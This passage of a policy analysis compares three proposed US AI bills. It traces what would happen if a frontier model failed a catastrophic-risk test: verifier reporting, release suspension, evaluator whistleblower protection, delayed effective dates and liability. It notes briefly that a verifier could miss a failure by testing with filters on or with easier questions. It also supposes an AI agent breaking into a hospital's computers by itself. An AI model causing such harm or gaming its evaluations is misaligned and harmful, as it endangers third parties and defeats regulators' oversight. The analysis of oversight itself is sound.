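The verifier might intervene first. It has a right to the test records, but the July text requires the company to supply them only on request. The verifier has to report only every six months, unless it learns something that changes its earlier findings. If it requested the records in the second week and found an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce would hear within 72 hours and could suspend the release that day. With one final order, the suspension could last up to 135 days before the secretary had to renew it. If the verifier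 thought the risk serious but not imminent, it would recommend fixes. The company would have 14 days to reply, and the bill does not itself forbid a release during the dispute.

If the verifier never asked, the public might not learn of the result until release day, when the company would have to publish its risk assessments. The evaluator could speak up sooner, but if the company fired her for it, she would have to rely on state law.

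Under MONITOR, the company could not release the model without approval, so staying silent would not help it meet its release date. Its filters would have to satisfy the regulator rather than its own managers. The weak point is the information in the application, because a private verifier might miss the failure by testing the model with its filters on or by using easier questions. The evaluator's knowledge would then matter a great deal, but the bill as Hashim and colleagues describe it does not protect her if she shares it. They also describe approval as a requirement for release, which leaves open whether the company could use the model internally while it waited.

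Under the SAFE AI bill, government evaluators would test a model before anyone used it, even inside the company that built it, so they might find problems themselves. If the model failed the government's standard, the company would have to fix it, and the secretary of commerce could block its release.

The company's own evaluator would also be better off than under the other two bills, because she could talk to a federal official in the building. In California, that conversation could count as a report to a federal authority under SB 53.

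Assuming the bills are in force hides a serious weakness, which is how slowly they would take effect. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028, and until then the government would have mainly its emergency power. FRONTIER's July text is not much faster. Commerce would have about six months to write rules for verifiers, and companies would then have up to a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. If an evaluator ran the failed test in 2027, neither bill would yet require a verifier or government tester, and only state law would protect her.

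### Who pays after an attack

If the company released the model and someone used it to kill people, FRONTIER's July text would not make the developer liable for the deaths, but it would leave states free to apply their general laws, including negligence law. Victims would have to persuade a court that the company had failed to take reasonable care and that its failure helped cause the attack. A company that released the model after seeing it fail a test would have a weak defense.

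FRONTIER would protect the verifier from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury, so a business ruined by a quarantine could not sue the verifier. Even under that exception, victims would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

The June draft had a similar immunity. Without some protection from liability, few testing firms would take the work, because one epidemic could produce claims far larger than any of them could pay. But a verifier that cannot be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful. The threat of losing its license would help, and a cap on damages would preserve more of the incentive than near-total immunity.

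SAFE AI would go furthest on liability, according to Hashim and colleagues, by making developers legally responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That provision fits an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers by itself better than it fits a biological attack, in which the attacker is a person and the model only gives advice. The victims could argue that giving the advice was an unintended action, but the developer would reply that the attacker, not the model, had acted against them. If the sponsors want developers to pay when their models help someone make a weapon, they should write that into the bill.

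A House Democrat's draft would also make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. According to the November framework, legal protections for makers of military equipment can shield AI companies when their models fail, even if the companies should have foreseen the risk.

Liability also affects what employees can accomplish. An evaluator's written warning would be powerful evidence that the company knew of the danger, which gives managers a reason to take it seriously but also to discourage people from putting such warnings in writing. Based on the available descriptions, none of the three bills would punish managers who discourage written warnings.
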